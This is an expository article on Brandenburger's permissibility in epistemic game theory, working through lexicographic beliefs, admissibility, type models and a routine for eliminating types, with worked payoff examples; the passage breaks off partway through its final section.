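# Permissible strategies in games: lexicographic beliefs and common full belief in rationality

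## Why ruling nothing out conflicts with trusting an opponent to be rational

Permissibility is a concept in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what other people choose. A strategy is permissible if it is open to a player who rules out nothing the opponent might do but still trusts the opponent to act sensibly. The economist Adam Brandenburger defined the concept in 1992. It belongs to epistemic game theory, which studies what players believe about each other's choices and beliefs, and which choices those beliefs can support. Liu (2018), in *Characterizing Permissibility, Proper Rationalizability, and Iterated Admissibility by Incomplete Information*, traces permissibility back to Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium of 1975, in which players allow for small mistakes by their opponents.

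With ordinary probabilities, caution about what an opponent will do often conflicts with trust that the opponent is rational. Brandenburger's definition is one way to resolve this conflict.

### Games, beliefs and best replies

In a finite two-player game, each player has a finite list of strategies and receives a payoff that depends on the strategies both players choose. The players choose simultaneously, so neither can react to the other. In the game below, Ann chooses a row and Bob chooses a column. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's.

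| | L | R | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **M** | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | 2, 3 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The strategies in the table are pure strategies. A player can also use a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over pure strategies. For example, the player could toss a coin to choose between U and D.

Ann does not know what Bob will do. The standard theory represents her uncertainty by a belief, which assigns a probability to each of Bob's strategies. The expected payoff of one of her strategies is the average of its payoffs, weighted by those probabilities. If she gives L probability 1/2 and R and C probability 1/4 each, then U has an expected payoff of 2, M of 1.75 and D of 0.75. A strategy is a best reply to a belief if no other strategy has a higher expected payoff under that belief, and a player is rational if she chooses a best reply to the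 belief she holds. A player can be rational in this sense however odd her belief is.

The only part of Ann's belief that matters in this game is the probability *r* that Bob plays R. Her expected payoffs are 2 for U, 2 − *r* for M and 3*r* for D. U is a best reply when *r* is at most 2/3, and D is a best reply when *r* is at least 2/3. M is a best reply only when *r* is zero, where it ties with U.

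A belief about a single opponent is the same mathematical object as a mixed strategy of that opponent, and textbooks often state results about beliefs in terms of mixed strategies. With three or more players, one must also decide whether a belief may treat the opponents' choices as correlated.

### Strict and weak dominance

Some strategies are poor choices whatever the player believes. Write *u*(*s*, *b*) for Ann's payoff when she plays *s* and Bob plays *b*. Strategy *s* strictly dominates strategy *t* if *u*(*s*, *b*) > *u*(*t*, *b*) for every *b*. It weakly dominates *t* if *u*(*s*, *b*) ≥ *u*(*t*, *b*) for every *b* and the inequality is strict for at least one *b*. The definitions for Bob are the same with the roles exchanged.

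In the table, U and M both give Ann 2 against L and against C, but against R, U gives her 2 and M gives her 1. U therefore weakly dominates M. No strategy, pure or mixed, strictly dominates M, because M already gives Ann 2 against L, which is the most she can get there.

A mixed strategy can strictly dominate a strategy that no pure strategy strictly dominates. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011) gives an example with three rows and two columns. The first row yields 2 in the left column and 0 in the right, the second yields 0 and 2, and the third yields 0 in both. Neither of the first two rows strictly dominates the third, because each ties with it in one column. An even mixture of the first two has an expected payoff of 1 in either column, so it strictly dominates the third. From here on, dominance includes dominance by a mixed strategy.

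Two results link dominance to belief, and almost everything in the theory of permissible strategies rests on them. For finite two-player games:

- A strategy is not strictly dominated exactly when it is a best reply to some belief.
- A strategy is not weakly dominated exactly when it is a best reply to some belief that gives every strategy of the opponent positive probability.

Apt credits both to a 1984 paper by David Pearce. One direction of each is easy to see. If *s* weakly dominates *t*, a belief that leaves nothing out gives some weight to the cases where *s* does better. Since *t* never does better, it cannot be a best reply. It is harder to show the converse, that an undominated strategy is always a best reply to some belief. *Dominance and Optimality* (Cheng and Börgers, 2023) places both results in a general theory that also covers the comparison of lotteries and of experiments.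 In each case, under certain assumptions, an undominated choice is optimal in some situation.

M shows the difference between the two results. Nothing strictly dominates M, so by the first result it is a best reply to some belief, namely that Bob will certainly play L. But it is a best reply only to beliefs that give R probability zero, which the second result excludes.

Hardly anyone disputes that a rational player avoids strictly dominated strategies. Apt is more guarded about weakly dominated ones, calling the matter subtle and leaving it aside. The second result restates the matter in terms of beliefs. A player who avoids every weakly dominated strategy chooses as though the opponent might play any strategy. Game theorists call a strategy admissible if it is not weakly dominated. Dekel and Fudenberg (1990) use the term this way in *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*. In *Admissibility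 in Games*, Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008) consider admissibility reasonable on its face because it expresses the idea that a player takes all of the opponent's strategies into consideration. Admissibility also remains a common test of new solution concepts. For example, Kline, Huang and Man (2025), in *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium*, list among the merits of their proposed equilibrium that it never gives weight to a weakly dominated strategy.

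### The conflict

Suppose first that Ann and Bob are each rational, that each is certain the other is, that each is certain of the other's certainty, and so on without end, but that neither need be cautious. These assumptions exclude no strategy in this game. For Ann, U and M are best replies to L, and D is a best reply to R. For Bob, L is a best reply to U, C to M, and R to D. Every strategy is therefore a best reply to some belief under which the opponent chooses rationally. M and C are also best replies to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium.

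Suppose that both players are also cautious, meaning that each gives positive probability to every strategy the other might play. If Ann is cautious, she gives R some positive probability *r*. Her expected payoff from M is then lower than from U by exactly *r*, so she does not play M. Caution rules out no other strategy. U is a best reply to some cautious belief with a small *r*, D is a best reply to one with a large *r*, and each of Bob's three strategies is a best reply to some cautious belief.

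Bob can follow this reasoning about Ann, so if he is certain that she is rational and cautious, he must give M probability zero. But Bob is cautious too, so he must also give M positive probability, and no probability distribution does both.

The conflict affects what Bob does. Let *u*, *m* and *d* be the probabilities he gives to U, M and D, so that L has an expected payoff of *u* + *m*, R of *u* + *d* and C of 3*m*. If Bob trusts Ann completely and sets *m* to zero, R has an expected payoff of 1, L equals it only if he is certain of U, and C has an expected payoff of 0. If instead he gives M a little probability out of caution, L is better than R when *m* exceeds *d* and worse when *d* exceeds *m*, however small both are. If Bob is 99.8 per cent sure of U, his choice depends entirely on how he divides the remaining 0.2 per cent between M and D, even though trusting Ann means giving these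 possibilities little or no probability.

Samuelson (1991), in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge*, explained why the two ideas conflict. The usual argument for admissibility, which means avoiding weakly dominated strategies, is that a player cannot be entirely sure what an opponent will do and so should stick to safe strategies. But once it is common knowledge that players avoid weakly dominated strategies (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on), each player does know something about what the other will do. In Samuelson's model, this knowledge is stronger than even a belief with probability one.

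Samuelson proved that in one of his examples, the assumption that admissibility is common knowledge contradicts itself. The first player chooses between T and B, and the second between L and R. T is as good as B for the first player if the second plays L, and better if the second plays R. The second player prefers L if T is certain and R if B is certain. As long as R is possible, admissibility requires the first player to choose T. The second player, knowing this, chooses only L. But once L is certain, T and B are equally good for the first player, so admissibility no longer rules out B. Since B is possible again, the second player has no reason to exclude R, and the same reasoning repeats.

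The contradiction arises only if a player must keep every strategy that admissibility fails to exclude, as Samuelson acknowledged. He kept this condition because he wanted to isolate the effect of admissibility, and a player who dropped further strategies would be acting on some other principle.

The other feature is that players judge dominance only against the opponent's strategies that they still regard as possible. For Ann and Bob this produces more than one solution, though no contradiction. In one, Ann is certain of R and plays D, while Bob is certain of D and plays R. In another, Ann regards only L and C as possible and so keeps both U and M, which each give her 2 against either strategy, while Bob regards only U and M as possible and so keeps both L and C. Ann therefore keeps M, the only strategy that caution removes from the original table. Both solutions are consistent only because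 the players are no longer cautious, since in each Ann rules out something that Bob could do. Samuelson also found multiple solutions in other games and concluded that common knowledge of admissibility may not be enough to determine which strategies players should discard.

He reports that Tilman Börgers had also argued, in 1989, that weak admissibility and common knowledge inherently contradict each other, and had responded by making rationality only approximately common knowledge. *Lexicographic beliefs and assumption* (Dekel, Friedenberg and Siniscalchi, 2016) probably states the problem most briefly. If there are actions that a rational Bob would never take, Ann cannot use standard probabilities to be certain that Bob is rational and still give all his actions non-zero probability.

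### Permissibility as an answer

Brandenburger's answer was to let players rank possibilities instead of fitting them all into one distribution. His players hold lexicographic beliefs, which are sequences of probability distributions in which each later one matters only for breaking ties left by all the earlier ones. Bob can then take U as his leading hypothesis about Ann's play and put M and D later in the sequence. His belief still includes M, but M affects his choice only when his options do equally well against U. Brandenburger and colleagues later described this as a way to include and exclude a strategy at the same time.

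A strategy is permissible if a player could choose it while ruling out nothing the opponent might do, treating the opponent's rationality as the leading hypothesis, and being certain that the opponent reasons in the same way. Bob is certain that Ann, too, rules nothing out and takes his rationality as her leading hypothesis. But he takes it only as his leading hypothesis that she will act rationally on her beliefs, which leaves room for M. *Admissibility and Common Knowledge* (Asheim and Dufwenberg, 1996) credits Brandenburger with the name "permissible", and *Weak Belief and Permissibility* (Catonini and De Vito, 2016) restates his theorem that a short procedure of eliminating dominated strategies finds exactly the permissible strategies. Liu describes the drawback of this solution as a sacrifice of rationality, since a player who rules nothing out must still include in the ranking choices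 that no rational opponent would make.

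## How to write and use a lexicographic belief

A lexicographic belief is a finite sequence of probability distributions (*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₖ) over the same possibilities. In this section the possibilities are the opponent's strategies, though the full theory also covers the opponent's beliefs. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel introduced such beliefs into the theory of choice in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (1991). Their companion paper, *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (1991), describes *p*₁ as the player's primary theory of how the game will go, *p*₂ as the secondary theory, and so on. The distribution *p*₁ is usually called the primary belief.

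To compare her strategies, a player works out the expected payoff of each one at every level. Strategy *s* then has a list of numbers instead of a single one:

(*u*₁(*s*), *u*₂(*s*), …, *u*ₖ(*s*)), where *u*ⱼ(*s*) is the expected payoff of *s* under *p*ⱼ.

She ranks these lists as a dictionary orders words. At the first place where two lists differ, the list with the larger number ranks higher, regardless of the numbers after it. A strategy is optimal if no other strategy has a higher-ranked list.

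A player deems an opponent's strategy possible if her belief assigns it positive probability at some level. Her belief has full support if she deems all of the opponent's strategies possible, and caution now means having such a belief. She considers *b* infinitely more likely than *c*, written *b* ≫ *c*, if *b* first gets positive probability at an earlier level than *c*.

### Bob's choice between L and R

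Suppose Bob is certain of U at the first level, M at the second and D at the third, written U ≫ M ≫ D. The table gives his expected payoffs under this belief and under U ≫ D ≫ M.

| | U ≫ M ≫ D | U ≫ D ≫ M |
|---|---|---|
| **L** | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| **R** | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| **C** | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 3) |

Under U ≫ M ≫ D, C does worse than L and R at the first level, so the 3 it would earn against M doesn't matter. L and R tie at the first level, but at the second level L gives 1 and R gives 0, so L is optimal. Under U ≫ D ≫ M, the same steps show that R is optimal. Bob has the same primary belief in both cases and rules nothing out in either.

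With an ordinary belief, Bob's choice depended on how he divided the last fraction of a per cent of probability between M and D. In a lexicographic belief, the second level makes that division, and it can give positive probability to both. If *p*₂ gives M probability *m* and D the rest, L has the list (1, *m*) and R has (1, 1 − *m*). Bob chooses L if *m* is above one half and R if it is below. At exactly one half, both are optimal unless a third level breaks the tie.

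C is optimal under a different primary belief. If Bob's belief is M ≫ U ≫ D, C gives him 3 at the first level, while L gives 1 and R gives 0. Bob is also cautious with this belief, so caution alone does not exclude C. But C is optimal only if the primary belief assigns M a probability of at least 1/4, so a condition on the primary belief can rule it out.

Caution still rules out M for Ann, however late R appears in the sequence. U and M give her the same expected utility at every level until the first one that assigns R positive probability, where U gives her more.

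### The axiom that lexicographic beliefs relax

Economists usually justify expected utility by deriving it from axioms about preference, and Blume and colleagues derived the lexicographic rule in the same way. Their decision maker faces a finite set of states and chooses among acts, each of which yields some consequence, or a lottery over consequences, in every state. In a game, the states are the opponent's strategies and each of the player's own strategies is an act. Ordinary expected utility follows from five axioms:

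- **Order.** The player can compare any two acts, and her comparisons are transitive.
- **Independence.** If she prefers *x* to *y*, she prefers a mixture of *x* and *z* to the same mixture of *y* and *z*. The same holds for indifference.
- **Nontriviality.** She strictly prefers some act to some other.
- **Archimedean property.** If she prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, then some mixture of *x* and *z* is better than *y* and another is worse.
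- **State independence.** She ranks consequences in the same way in every state that matters to her at all.

Bob's preferences violate the Archimedean property. Under U ≫ M ≫ D, he prefers L to R and R to C, so the property requires that he prefer some mixture of L and C to R. He prefers R to every such mixture, because any chance of C, even one in a billion, lowers his expected payoff against U below the 1 he gets from R. Payoffs against M and D matter only when the payoffs against U are equal.

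Blume and colleagues kept the other axioms and required the Archimedean property only for acts that differ in a single state. Within a state, the player still trades off how good a consequence is against her chance of getting it, but one state may count infinitely more than another.

Their proof builds on a 1954 theorem by Hausner. As *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) restates it, the order and independence axioms still lead to expected utility without the Archimedean property (continuity), but the utilities are vectors compared lexicographically. Blume and colleagues then use the weakened axiom and state independence to get one ordinary utility function for consequences, so only the probabilities change from level to level. A player never needs more levels than there are states. Her preferences fix *p*₁ completely, but they fix each later level only up to mixing in earlier ones. For example,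 if Bob replaced M at his second level with an even mixture of U and M, he would still rank every pair of acts the same way.

Blume and colleagues obtained full caution by extending state independence to every state, so that no state is irrelevant to the player. Each state must then have positive probability at some level. Ordinary expected utility has only one distribution, so under the same axiom that distribution must give every state positive probability. All odds are then finite, and nobody can be certain that an opponent will play a particular strategy. Blume and colleagues point out that such preferences could not describe an equilibrium in pure strategies. With several levels, Bob can be certain of U in his primary belief and still satisfy the stronger axiom.

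Full support also gives the player a belief conditional on any event, however unexpected. An ordinary belief that is certain of U gives no belief conditional on Ann not playing U, because the usual formula divides by zero. With a lexicographic belief, the player applies the formula at each level that gives the event positive probability and discards the other levels. Conditional on Ann not playing U, Bob's belief U ≫ M ≫ D becomes M ≫ D, and C would then be his best choice. In a simultaneous game, Bob does not learn before choosing that Ann did not play U, but in games with successive moves a player can observe a move that she did not expect.

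A related tool, the conditional probability system, assigns a distribution directly to every event that a player might learn. *The relationship between strong belief and assumption* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2023) defines maps in both directions between such systems and lexicographic beliefs. But the two lead to different choices. In sequential equilibrium, a solution concept for games with successive moves, players use their later beliefs only when events contradict the earlier ones. Blume and colleagues contrast these players with their own, who always use later beliefs to break ties and therefore never choose a weakly dominated strategy if their beliefs have full support.

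A drawback of the weakened axiom is that no gain at the second level makes up for any loss at the first. Bob would still refuse C under U ≫ M ≫ D even if it paid him a million against M instead of 3. Blume and colleagues illustrate this with two bets on a die. The bettor's primary belief spreads probability evenly over the six faces, and her second level spreads it over the twelve edges on which the die might balance. One bet pays *v* dollars if face 1 comes up, and the other pays one dollar on face 2 or on any edge. She prefers the first bet if *v* is above one and the second otherwise, so no value of *v* makes her indifferent.

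### Collapsing the levels into one distribution

A strategy that is optimal under a full-support lexicographic belief is admissible. The proof combines the sequence of distributions into one, with very small weights on the later levels.

Let *s* be optimal under (*p*₁, …, *p*ₖ) and let *t* be any other strategy. Write *d*ⱼ for the amount by which the expected payoff of *s* exceeds that of *t* at level *j*. Because *s* is optimal, either every *d*ⱼ is zero or the first one that is not zero is positive. Now take a small positive number *e* and form the distribution

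*q* = (*p*₁ + *e p*₂ + … + *e*ᵏ⁻¹ *p*ₖ) / (1 + *e* + … + *e*ᵏ⁻¹).

Under *q*, the advantage of *s* over *t* is proportional to *d*₁ + *e d*₂ + … + *e*ᵏ⁻¹ *d*ₖ. If *d*ⱼ is the first term that is not zero, this sum equals

*e*ʲ⁻¹ (*d*ⱼ + *e d*ⱼ₊₁ + …).

As *e* shrinks, the bracket approaches *d*ⱼ, which is positive, so *s* does better than *t* once *e* is small enough. If every *d*ⱼ is zero, the two strategies tie. Because *s* is compared with finitely many strategies, a single *e* works for all of them, and *s* is a best reply to the resulting *q*. Since the lexicographic belief has full support, *q* gives every strategy of the opponent positive probability, and a best reply to such a distribution cannot be weakly dominated.

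For Bob, slightly simpler weights do the same work: 1 − *e* − *e*² on U, *e* on M and *e*² on D. His expected payoffs are then

- 1 − *e*² from L,
- 1 − *e* from R,
- 3*e* from C.

L beats R whenever *e* is between 0 and 1. It beats C when 3*e* < 1 − *e*², which is true for positive *e* below (√13 − 3)/2, or about 0.30. The weights therefore do not have to be tiny in this game. With *e* = 0.1, Bob gives U, M and D probabilities of 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01, and expects 0.99 from L, 0.90 from R and 0.30 from C.

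Blume and colleagues prove a stronger version. For any finite set of acts, there is a sequence of weights shrinking to zero under which the single distribution reproduces every strict preference between those acts, not only the best choice.

Conversely, every admissible strategy is a best reply to some distribution that assigns positive probability to every possibility, and such a distribution is a lexicographic belief with one level. Lexicographic beliefs with full support therefore justify exactly the admissible strategies, as ordinary cautious beliefs do. Lexicographic beliefs add a separate primary belief, on which a theory can impose its own conditions.

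No single value of *e* is small enough for every game. If C's payoff against M were a million, L would remain optimal only for *e* below about one millionth. Making *e* an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every positive real number, avoids the need to choose a new value for each game. Blume and colleagues prove that a single distribution with infinitesimal probabilities can represent the same preferences as a full-support lexicographic belief.

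### Whether the levels may overlap

In U ≫ M ≫ D no strategy gets positive probability at more than one level. Some theorists require this of every lexicographic belief. *p*₂ can then be interpreted as what the player would believe if she learned that everything in *p*₁ was false. Blume and colleagues characterise such beliefs with a version of the Archimedean axiom that is between the ordinary one and their weaker one in strength. It divides the states into groups, applies the ordinary axiom within each group, and makes each group infinitely more likely than the next.

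Dekel and colleagues object that this axiom only restates the requirement that the levels be disjoint. A person may be confident that a coin is fair and have a secondary hypothesis that it favours heads. These levels overlap because both hypotheses give heads and tails positive probability. They add that levels that are disjoint in a larger belief may overlap in a part of it. Suppose an outsider's first theory is that two players each choose A or B with equal probability, and the second is that one of them chooses A and the other C, with either arrangement equally likely. No pair of choices is possible under both theories, but the first player may choose A under either.

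Overlap between levels also allows finer comparisons. If heads and tails are equally likely at the first level and heads is certain at the second, then heads is more likely than tails, but by less than any positive real number. *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* describes such a belief as making one possibility very slightly more likely than another.

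The question has practical consequences for permissibility, as one game shows. Catonini and De Vito (2023) take the game from Brandenburger and colleagues in *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility*. The table gives only Ann's payoffs. Bob gets 0 from Left and 1 from Centre or Right, whatever Ann does.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 0 | 0 | 4 |
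| **Bottom** | 3 | 2 | 2 |

A rational Bob never plays Left, so if Ann's primary belief is that he is rational, it gives Left probability zero. Bottom is then a best reply only if Centre and Right have probability 1/2 each, in which case all three rows have an expected payoff of 2. If levels may not overlap, the second level, which breaks the tie, must give Left probability 1. Ann then rejects Bottom, because against Left it gives 3 and Top gives 4. But if the second level may include Right again, it can give Left probability 3/5 and Right 2/5. The expected payoffs at that level are 2.4 from Top, 1.6 from Middle and 2.6 from Bottom, so Bottom is optimal.

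Banning overlap between strategies would therefore rule out a choice that a cautious and trusting Ann can justify. Permissibility allows overlap because its conditions concern only the primary belief and full support.

### Two meanings of "infinitely more likely"

One strategy is infinitely more likely than another if it first appears at an earlier level. Comparing events is harder because an event such as "Ann plays U or D" can have members at several levels. The two definitions in use give different results for some events.

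Blume and colleagues define "infinitely more likely" through preferences between arbitrary acts. If two events *S* and *T* cannot both occur, *S* is infinitely more likely than *T* when the following condition holds. Whenever the player strictly prefers an act *x* to an act *y* given *S*, she still strictly prefers *x* given that *S* or *T* occurs, no matter what *x* and *y* yield in *T*.

The other definition, from K. C. Lo (1999), uses only bets. A player considers *E* infinitely more likely than *F* if she prefers a bet on *E* to a bet on *F* with the same losing outcome, however large the prize for *F*. Catonini and De Vito give an equivalent test for lexicographic beliefs when *E* and *F* cannot both occur. The first level at which *E* has positive probability must come before the first level at which *F* does.

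The two definitions disagree when Bob's belief is U ≫ M ≫ D. U is infinitely more likely than M by either definition. If the first event is enlarged to "U or D", it is still infinitely more likely than M by Lo's definition, since Bob would rather bet on it at any prize, but not by the other definition. Given that Ann plays U or D, Bob prefers R to L, because they tie against U and R does better against D. Once M is also possible, he prefers L, because L does better against M, which comes before D in his ranking. Under Lo's definition, enlarging the first event never destroys the relation, a property logicians call monotonicity.

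Ann's belief in the second game shows another difference between the two definitions. Centre and Right are each infinitely more likely than Left by both definitions, but the event "Centre or Right" is infinitely more likely than Left only by Lo's. It fails the definition of Blume and colleagues because Ann's preference between Top and Middle changes when Left is included. Given Centre or Right, she prefers Middle to Top, since her second level then puts all its probability on Right, but with Left included she prefers Top to Middle. Blume and colleagues noticed this failure themselves, in an example with a coin that might land on its edge.

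Permissibility uses Lo's definition of "infinitely more likely". Either an event or its complement must have positive probability at the first level, so the event is infinitely more likely than its complement exactly when the primary belief gives it probability one. Catonini and De Vito call this weak belief, and argue that only a monotone relation can give it a foundation in preferences. The definition of Blume and colleagues leads instead to "assumption", the stronger condition that Brandenburger and colleagues use to analyze iterated admissibility. If Bob had to consider "U or D" infinitely more likely than M in that stronger sense, he would have to rank D above M and would choose R.

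## How to build a model of types and check its beliefs

Bob's belief U ≫ M ≫ D describes what Ann might do but not what she might believe. Permissibility requires both, because Bob's leading hypothesis must be that Ann is rational, and whether U is rational for her depends on what she believes about him. Her beliefs about him include beliefs about his beliefs, and so on without end. Game theorists call this infinite list a belief hierarchy and use types to write it down in a finite space.

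A type is a label for a player's whole state of mind. Each type has a lexicographic belief about pairs of an opponent's strategy and type. Because the opponent's types also have beliefs, one can recover beliefs of any order by going back and forth between the players' types.

A finite lexicographic epistemic model for a two-player game consists of

- a finite set of types for each player, and
- for each type, a lexicographic belief (*p*₁, …, *p*ₖ), where every *p*ⱼ is a probability distribution over pairs (*s*, *t*′) of an opponent's strategy *s* and an opponent's type *t*′.

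This definition and its tests come from Perea's *Epistemic Game Theory* (2012), and Liu restates them compactly. With more than two players, each pair becomes a list with a strategy and a type for every opponent.

The smallest model for Ann and Bob has one type each:

- a1: (L, b1) ≫ (R, b1) ≫ (C, b1)
- b1: (U, a1) ≫ (M, a1) ≫ (D, a1)

If Ann has type a1, her belief about Bob's choice is L ≫ R ≫ C. Her belief includes only Bob's type b1, so she is certain at every level that his belief about her choice is U ≫ M ≫ D. Since b1 refers only to a1, she is also certain that he is certain that her own belief is L ≫ R ≫ C. The circular reference between a1 and b1 causes no problem, because we can read off a belief of any given order in finitely many steps.

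A type specifies a player's beliefs but not her strategy. Her type and the payoff table together determine which strategies are optimal for her, but she may still play another one. For example, the pair (M, a1) represents an Ann who has the beliefs of a1 and plays M, although U would be better. Bob needs such pairs in order to be cautious, because they let him treat M as possible without changing his view of what Ann believes.

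### The formal tests

Let *t* be a type with belief (*p*₁, …, *p*ₖ). It deems the pair (*s*, *t*′) possible if *p*ⱼ(*s*, *t*′) > 0 at some level *j*, and it deems the type *t*′ possible if it deems some pair containing *t*′ possible. Types do not affect payoffs, so to find the optimal strategies for *t*, one adds up each opponent strategy's probability over all types at each level, then compares the lists of expected payoffs as before.

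The two basic tests are:

- **Caution.** For every opponent type *t*′ that *t* deems possible, and for every opponent strategy *s*, *t* deems (*s*, *t*′) possible.
- **Primary belief in rationality.** If *p*₁(*s*, *t*′) > 0, then *s* is optimal for *t*′.

In the second test, "optimal" means optimal under the whole belief of *t*′, not just its first level. For example, M ties with U at the first level of a1's belief but does worse at the second, so M is not optimal for a1.

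Both tests apply to one type at a time. A third definition extends them to what the player believes about the opponent's beliefs. Let *P* be any property that a type may have.

- A type expresses 0-fold full belief in *P* if it has *P*.
- A type expresses (*n* + 1)-fold full belief in *P* if it deems possible only types that express *n*-fold full belief in *P*.
- A type expresses common full belief in *P* if it expresses *n*-fold full belief in *P* for every *n* = 0, 1, 2, ….

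A belief is "full" if it holds at every level. Catonini and De Vito call this "certain belief" because the player treats anything that contradicts it as impossible.

A strategy is permissible if some finite lexicographic epistemic model contains a type that expresses common full belief in caution and in primary belief in rationality, and the strategy is optimal for that type.

One suitable type in one model is therefore enough to show that a strategy is permissible, and the analyst is free to choose the model. However, the analyst cannot use a single model to show that a strategy is not permissible, because a different model might contain a type that supports it. As Catonini and De Vito point out, using a small model in effect means assuming that the players share some context, such as a history or a convention, which makes them ignore all beliefs outside the model.

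### A routine for checking a model

Common full belief involves infinitely many conditions, but in a finite model one can check all of them by deleting types:

1. Find the optimal strategies of every type.
2. Delete every type that fails caution or primary belief in rationality.
3. Delete every remaining type that deems a deleted type possible. Repeat this step until it deletes nothing more.

The types left after step 2 express 0-fold full belief in both properties. The first pass through step 3 removes those that fail the 1-fold condition, the second pass removes those that fail the 2-fold condition, and so on. Each pass except the last removes at least one type, so the routine must end. The surviving types deem only one another possible and form a smaller model. Deleting types never changes the belief of a type that survives, so steps 1 and 2 don't need to be repeated.

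The table applies step 1 to a model with two types for each player.

| Type | Belief | Expected payoffs by level | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | (L, b1) ≫ (R, b1) ≫ (C, b1) | U (2, 2, 2), M (2, 1, 2), D (0, 3, 0) | U |
| b1 | (U, a1) ≫ (M, a1) ≫ (D, a1) | L (1, 1, 0), R (1, 0, 1), C (0, 3, 0) | L |
| a2 | (R, b2) ≫ (L, b2) ≫ (C, b2) | U (2, 2, 2), M (1, 2, 2), D (3, 0, 0) | D |
| b2 | (D, a2) ≫ (U, a2) ≫ (M, a2) | L (0, 1, 1), R (1, 1, 0), C (0, 0, 3) | R |

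Each type deems only one opponent type possible and combines it with all three strategies, so all four types are cautious. Primary belief in rationality depends only on the first pair in each row. L is optimal for b1, U for a1, R for b2 and D for a2, so all four types also primarily believe in the opponent's rationality. Step 2 therefore deletes nothing, and step 3 has nothing to do. U and D are permissible for Ann, and L and R are permissible for Bob.

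The types a1 and b1 refer only to each other, as do a2 and b2, but the actual players' types need not come from the same pair. If Ann has type a2 and Bob has type b1, she plays D, he plays L, and both get 0. Each makes a choice that the other's primary belief excluded. Permissibility restricts how players reason about each other but doesn't require their beliefs to be true.

No larger model would add M or C to the list. Ann cannot rationally choose M if she is cautious. Bob can rationally choose C only if his primary belief gives M a probability of at least 1/4. But if he is certain that Ann is cautious, and his primary belief is that she is rational, that belief must give M probability zero.

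### Types that fail

To see the routine delete something, add one more type for each player:

- b3: (M, a1) ≫ (U, a1) ≫ (D, a1)
- a3: (C, b3) ≫ (L, b3) ≫ (R, b3)

For type b3, Bob's expected payoffs are (1, 1, 0) from L, (0, 1, 1) from R and (3, 0, 0) from C, so C is optimal. b3 is cautious, but its primary belief consists of the pair (M, a1), and M is not optimal for a1. Step 2 therefore deletes b3.

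Replacing a1 with a type of Ann for which M is optimal, such as one that is certain of L and never considers R, would not be enough for b3 to pass every step. Bob would pass the test of primary belief in rationality, but he would fail step 3 because he would deem an incautious Ann possible.

The type a3 is cautious, because it combines b3 with all of Bob's strategies, and it has primary belief in rationality, because C is optimal for b3. It survives step 2, and step 3 deletes it only because it deems b3 possible. If Ann has this type, she is rational and considers Bob rational, but she thinks he expects her to make a choice she has no reason to make.

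Such faults can be any number of steps away. Suppose Bob had another type that ranked (U, a3), (M, a3) and (D, a3) in that order. It would pass step 2 because U is optimal for a3, and it would survive the first pass through step 3 because a3 survived step 2. The second pass would delete it. This type therefore expresses 1-fold but not 2-fold full belief in the two properties.

U is the optimal strategy for a3, with expected payoffs of (2, 2, 2), compared with (2, 2, 1) from M and (0, 0, 3) from D. Deleting a3 removes one reason for choosing U, but U remains permissible because a1 also supports it. C loses its only support in this model when the routine deletes b3, but ruling C out requires the argument about all models.

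### Doubts about how the opponent reasons

Common full belief rules out even a remote suspicion that the opponent reasons differently. Let a4 be a type of Ann whose belief has two levels. The first level assigns probability 1 to (L, b1), and the second assigns probability 1/5 to each of the other five pairs that combine L, R or C with b1 or b3.

At the second level, L has a total probability of 1/5, and R and C have 2/5 each. Ann's expected payoffs are (2, 2) from U, (2, 1.6) from M and (0, 1.2) from D, so U is optimal. She is cautious because she deems all three strategies possible for each of the two types she deems possible. Her primary belief contains only L, which is optimal for b1. But she deems b3 possible, so step 3 deletes a4, as it deleted a3.

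Suppose instead that each order of belief has to hold only in the primary belief. Ann must then primarily believe that Bob is rational, that he primarily believes she is rational, and so on, but her later levels are unrestricted. Step 3 of the routine would delete a type only if its primary belief gave a deleted type positive probability. This would keep a4, whose primary belief contains only b1, but still delete a3, whose primary belief is certain of b3.

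The two versions differ in which departures from the leading hypothesis they allow. Under common full belief, Ann may think at a later level that Bob has the right beliefs but plays R by mistake, which is the pair (R, b1). She may not think that he plays L, a sensible strategy, for the wrong reasons, which is the pair (L, b3). This is a little odd as a description of trust, because if Ann takes Bob's rationality only as her leading hypothesis, it is not obvious why she should be absolutely certain of how he reasons. In its defence, common full belief explains every departure in the same simple way, as a slip by an opponent who thinks correctly, which is close to the small mistakes in Selten's perfect equilibrium.

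The choice of version does not affect which strategies are allowed. Liu (2018), in *Ordered Kripke Model, Permissibility, and Convergence of Probabilistic Kripke Model*, considers models in which all players are cautious and defines common belief in rationality using only their level-1 beliefs. This allows exactly the permissible strategies. Catonini and De Vito get the same strategies from common weak belief, which also restricts only primary beliefs. Their condition is weaker than Liu's because a player's later levels may also contain opponents who are not cautious. They prove their result for a universal model that represents every hierarchy of lexicographic beliefs, but much smaller models are enough. In an earlier draft, they construct, for any finite two-player game, a model with one type per strategy that supports all the permissible strategies at once.

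Type a4 makes no difference to what Ann can justify. If we replace b3 by b1 throughout its belief, the second level gives probability 1/5 to (L, b1) and 2/5 each to (R, b1) and (C, b1). Ann's expected payoffs stay the same because they depend only on what Bob does, not on what he thinks, so U is still optimal. The new type deems only b1 possible, so it passes all the tests for common full belief.

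### Why a cautious player cannot fully believe in rationality

The theory requires full belief in caution but only primary belief in rationality. A stronger theory would require Bob to believe at every level that Ann is rational, so that his whole belief contained only pairs (*s*, *t*) in which *s* is optimal for *t*. In this game, Bob cannot meet this requirement if he is cautious.

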